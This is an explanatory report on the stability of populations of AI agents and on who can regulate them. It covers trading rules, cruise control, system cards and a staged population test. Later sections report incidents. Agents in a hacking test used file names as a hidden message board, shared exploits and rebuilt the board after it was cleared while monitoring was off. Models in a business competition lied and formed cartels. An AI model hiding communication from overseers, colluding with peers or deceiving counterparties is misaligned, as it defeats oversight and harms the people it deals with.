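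Changing roles had less consistent effects. One agent usually served as chair, with instructions to draw the discussion together. Removing those instructions slowed the growth on all five questions tested, but the evidence was strong on only two. Removing every role also slowed the growth when all the agents ran on one model, but nearly doubled its rate in the committee of five models, so simpler committees are not always steadier.

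Xie and colleagues built a program for teams that pass on factual claims. Before other agents read a message, the program splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It returns contradictions to the sender and, depending on the setting, either checks uncertain claims or labels them as unverified. With this program, the planted error failed to take over the final result in at least 89% of runs. The program doesn't change who talks to whom, but checking every uncertain claim takes time and money.

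Selective checking has an advantage over making agents less responsive, because an agent that ignores its peers avoids their mistakes but also misses their corrections. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo in which most measures that made models better at resisting wrong peers also made them worse at learning from right ones. Having the models reason before answering improved both abilities on questions they could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two harder sets of factual questions.

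## Rules and tests for whole populations of agents

The owner of a single agent can't apply many of the remedies in the earlier cases. A driver can't put radios in other people's cars, and a user whose agent waits its turn in a queue can't make other agents wait too. So when every agent has passed its own test and the population still fails, it is unclear who should be held responsible.

### Who can see the danger and who can act

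Four parties could address collective instability. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* is the firm or person that puts an agent to work. The *platform* runs the place where agents interact, such as an exchange, a marketplace or a job queue. The *regulator* sets rules for the other three.

| Party | Can observe | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model responds in tests, and how many agents use it through the developer's own servers | The model's habits and the default settings of its software |
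| Deployer | One agent's orders, messages and losses | That agent's instructions, limits and off switch |
| Platform | All orders or requests on that platform, but usually not which model produced them | Queueing rules, price bands, pauses and access |
| Regulator | Records from several platforms, mostly after the event | The duties of the other three |

Suppose 300 trading agents run on one model and would all sell on the same bad news. The developer may know that there are 300 of them but not what they hold. Each deployer knows what its own agent holds but not that 299 others would react the same way. The exchange sees every order, but only once the selling has started.

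A duty is only useful if the party that bears it can do something about the problem. By that standard, the deployer should be responsible for how strongly its agent amplifies a disturbance, the platform for the total load, and the developer for copies that all act alike. The regulator should be responsible for failures that cross platforms, such as the 2010 flash crash, which spread from Chicago to New York.

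How well rules and tests for a whole population work depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A firm that runs every agent itself can test and stop the whole group. Where several firms share a platform, each controls only its own agents, and a common agreement has to cover the rest. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to order a shutdown or make firms disclose which models they use.

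A firm can also misjudge which setting it is in. A customer-service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a group of agents as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it.

### What trading firms must already do

Financial regulators have dealt with automated agents for longer than most other regulators. SEC Rule 15c3-5 dates from November 2010, six months after the flash crash. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it covers every broker that trades on an exchange or gives customers access to one. The EU's counterpart for firms that trade by algorithm is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), better known as RTS 6.

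| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | Price, size, credit or capital, and apparent duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages and number of repeated executions |
| Kill function | No explicit requirement | The firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once |
| Tests before use | No explicit requirement | The algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading |
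| Stress test | No explicit requirement | Twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
| Yearly review | The chief executive certifies the controls | The firm assesses itself and senior management approves the result |

Both rules prevent customers who trade through another firm from controlling the limits on their orders. In the US, the limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must check their orders separately from any checks the clients make, and only that firm may change the settings of its checks. If a customer's agent tries to place an absurdly large order, the order is therefore subject to a limit that neither the agent nor the customer can change. But neither rule requires a firm to keep the limits separate from its own trading program, even though the limits that worked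 best in the simulated markets were outside the language model.

RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. A similar rule for online shops would have stopped the two booksellers' pricing programs. With a limit of ten increases in a row, at 27% a day, the book about flies would have gone from $135 to a little under $1,500 before a person had to look at the price.

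The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member can't, if the order book fills with erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

### One firm at a time

According to FINRA's *Market Access*, a guidance page from the US brokers' self-regulator, one purpose of Rule 15c3-5 is to protect "the stability of the financial system". But the limits the rule requires apply to each broker and its customers. If 200 brokers each stay within their limits and all sell in the same minute, none of them has broken the rule.

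The European stress test also checks only whether a firm's computers would keep working, not what its orders would do to the price. A firm whose trading peaked at 1 million shares a day has to show that its systems can handle 2 million. The requirement that an algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading comes closer to a population test. A firm may test for this in its own environment or in one provided by an exchange or supplier, but RTS 6 does not require other firms' algorithms to take part. The selling program of 2010 might well have passed a test against recorded data.

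The kill function cancels a firm's waiting orders, including its offers to buy, so it could do harm if many firms used it together. One firm can withdraw without much effect, but if most market makers withdraw in the same minute while prices are falling, they remove the buyers the market needs. RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorder, but a firm can only check this by assuming that the others stay in the market.

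Human monitoring is too slow to close the gap. RTS 6 requires an alert to reach the firm's staff within five seconds of a suspicious event. At their pace just before the 2010 pause, high-frequency traders would trade about 9,600 contracts in that time.

### Who answers for a bought model

Under RTS 6, a firm that buys its software from a supplier keeps all its duties. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes such a firm as "fully and solely responsible". This is clear and stops firms from blaming their suppliers, but it puts the whole duty on a firm that can't see how many others bought the same model.

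RTS 6 does not specifically mention AI, so ESMA explains how the existing duties apply. It asks firms to manage the risk that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change in behaviour. It also says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a model. The EU's AI Act currently adds little, because it does not class AI-based trading as high-risk.

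The briefing followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and a 2024 review of firms' order limits. Most firms had limits, but not all of those limits were robust. One weakness was the handling of large orders that a program splits into slices. If a program sells 100,000 shares in 1,000 slices of 100, every slice passes a limit of 500 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to each slice, the whole order and the running total.

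The same reasoning would apply to copies of one model. If 1,000 agents each sell 100 shares for the same reason, the market receives the same 100,000 shares, but they come from 1,000 owners and no firm's running total includes them all. ESMA's guidance does not extend to this case, but an exchange could cover it if orders carried a label for the model that produced them. RTS 6 already requires a firm to know which algorithm is behind each of its orders, so firms would mostly just need to pass that information on.

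### An easier case for regulators

Cruise control should be easier to regulate than trading, because a tester can measure the amplification factor on a single car. But keeping to the time gaps in the international standard does not guarantee string stability, as the worked example showed. All seven models that Gunter and colleagues found unstable were on general sale, so whatever rules applied to them did not keep unstable cars off the road.

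A short rule could do so by requiring the factor to stay at or below 1 for every rhythm of the car ahead, including slow ones, at every gap setting a driver can choose. Manufacturers would not have to reveal their control programs, since the test needs only the speeds of two cars. As the earlier cases showed, though, such a rule might lead manufacturers to choose longer gaps or a less comfortable ride. Regulators would have to decide how much amplification to tolerate, perhaps by comparison with human drivers.

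### What AI developers test

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card* that describes how it performed in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers teams of agents. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, a team of ten copies found 93.6% of the answers, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Teams of five finished 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a large budget, and teams of ten finished 5.9 times as fast. The larger teams also cost more.

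This is a test of capability. Anthropic measured score, speed and cost, all the agents worked on the same task, and nobody deliberately disrupted them. A team can get a high average score even if one wrong message occasionally ruins all its work. The same set-up could measure stability if researchers planted a false finding in one agent's messages and checked whether a team of ten lost more answers than a team of five.

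In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found only one other group test in developers' system cards, a business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Claude models in the competition lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds, which Anthropic traced to particular kinds of training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. Cartels are a different problem from instability, but the case shows that a developer can act on the results of a group test.

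Anderson argues that safe agents often don't make a safe group. The main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. The agents used file names as a hidden message board, passed one another working exploits, and in at least one case gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. OpenAI once cleared the board without recognizing it, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

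The incident is weaker evidence about well-behaved agents because, as Anderson acknowledges, agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test. More generally, when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to go wrong too. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, since a copy might share their weakness.

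### Proposals for testing in stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for firms that run all their agents themselves. They recommend testing in stages and allowing greater potential harm only as evidence of safety grows.

Their 2026 study describes the procedure in more detail. A firm starts with a few agents with limited powers in an isolated copy of the real system, then gradually adds more agents and powers. It also deliberately causes faults, such as delayed replies, contradictory results or an agent that stops responding, and measures whether the group contains, amplifies or recovers from them.

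Reid and colleagues suggest that agreements between firms that share a platform should require joint tests in a shared environment. A firm without access to such tests can build stand-ins for the other firms' agents, for example from copies of its own. Reid and colleagues warn that the results then depend heavily on the firm's guesses about those agents. Copies of its own agent are also a poor choice for studying how varied the real population is.

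### A population test, step by step

The methods from the earlier cases can be combined into one test. It starts with choosing several disturbances, because a population that absorbs one kind may amplify another. At least one should hit a single agent, like a planted error, and at least one should hit every agent at once, like a false headline or a server failure. It helps to draw the feedback loops first. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes Agentology, a graphical language for drawing them, which researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany tested on an imagined electricity grid. A drawing can show where a disturbance might return to its source, but not whether it will have grown by then.

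Next, the tester measures one agent's amplification factor by varying its input. For an ordering agent, customer demand could swing between 6 and 10 cases a week, at several frequencies. Suppose the agent's orders swing by 3 cases either side of the average when demand swings by 2. Its factor is then 1.5, and over four identical tiers the swing grows to about 10 cases either side of 8. The factory would have to stop in the weeks when orders are lowest. A language model's answers also vary at random, so the tester has to repeat each run. If an order varies by a standard deviation of 3 cases, the average of 100 runs is accurate to about 0.3 cases.

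The third step is to measure how alike the agents are, by giving them the same situations and correlating their responses. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the formula for the variance of a crowd's average implies that they are only as steady as

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent agents. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.01, this is 91. The situations should include shocks as well as calm periods, because models that differ in calm conditions may all react to bad news in the same way.

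Then the tester simulates growing numbers of agents, such as 10, 20 and 40, and continues past the number expected in real use until something fails, which shows how large the safety margin is. Each size needs many runs, because even if none of 30 runs ends in a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a crash.

The last step is to set limits. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is too low. To keep a fall below $2, all the agents together may sell at most 160 shares a second. Each agent there can sell 300 shares every four minutes, or 1.25 a second, so the market can take 128 agents without a limit. With more agents, each one's allowance has to shrink:

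| Agents | Shares each may sell per four-minute decision |
|---|---|
| 128 | 300 |
| 400 | 96 |
| 800 | 48 |

The exchange can work out this allowance, but a deployer can't, because it depends on how many other agents there are. The exchange would also have to spread the sales over the four minutes, since copies of one model tend to sell at the same moment. The tester should then repeat the simulation with the limits switched on, because a limit can itself cause a crash, as the shared stop-loss did.

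### Objections

The most obvious problem is cost. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states of a group grows extremely fast as agents join, and that random variation makes many repetitions necessary. But much of the test doesn't require running the whole group. A tester can measure one agent's factor using only that agent, and comparing seven models in pairs takes 21 comparisons, however many agents run on them. For the large simulations, a tester can simulate the models from their measured behaviour and then check a few runs with live models. The expense is easier to justify for an exchange than for a team of agents that drafts newsletters.

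A harder objection is that nobody can test a population that does not exist yet. New models will arrive, and agents that adapt to one another may behave differently next year than they did in the test. Some limits work without predicting these changes. If no car amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, a line of any length is string stable, whatever cars join it later. A cap on total sales per second also works regardless of who is selling. No comparable guarantee exists for a committee of language models, so the best a deployer can do is test again whenever a model or the size of the group changes.

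Firms may also refuse to take part in joint tests, since a trading algorithm is worth little once rivals can study it. An exchange could run the test and tell each firm only how its own agent affected the result. RTS 6 already allows firms to use an exchange's test environment, so this would extend an existing practice. Firms might still tune their agents to pass, so the exchange would have to vary the disturbances and keep some secret.

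Pauses and blocks sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. In an average calm hour, the order freeze in the simulated market kept 400 DeepSeek agents from trading for about six minutes. A long-term investor would hardly notice this, but a market maker would be absent for a tenth of the day, leaving other traders without its orders to trade against.

Existing rules soften this in two ways. ESMA recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader before an order reaches the firm's hard limit. RTS 6 also lets a firm send a blocked order in exceptional cases, if its risk managers have checked it and a designated person approves. This review is practical for one unusual order on a quiet day, but in a crash, hundreds of firms might want an exception in the same minute, each with a good reason.

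Agents meet through shared calendars, documents and code even when nobody has planned it. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations yet connect their agents deliberately, so some firms will say these measures are premature. But a firm that waits for a deliberate connection may not notice when its agents have become a population. A deployer can already measure how one agent responds to a moving input, at little expense and without anyone else's permission.
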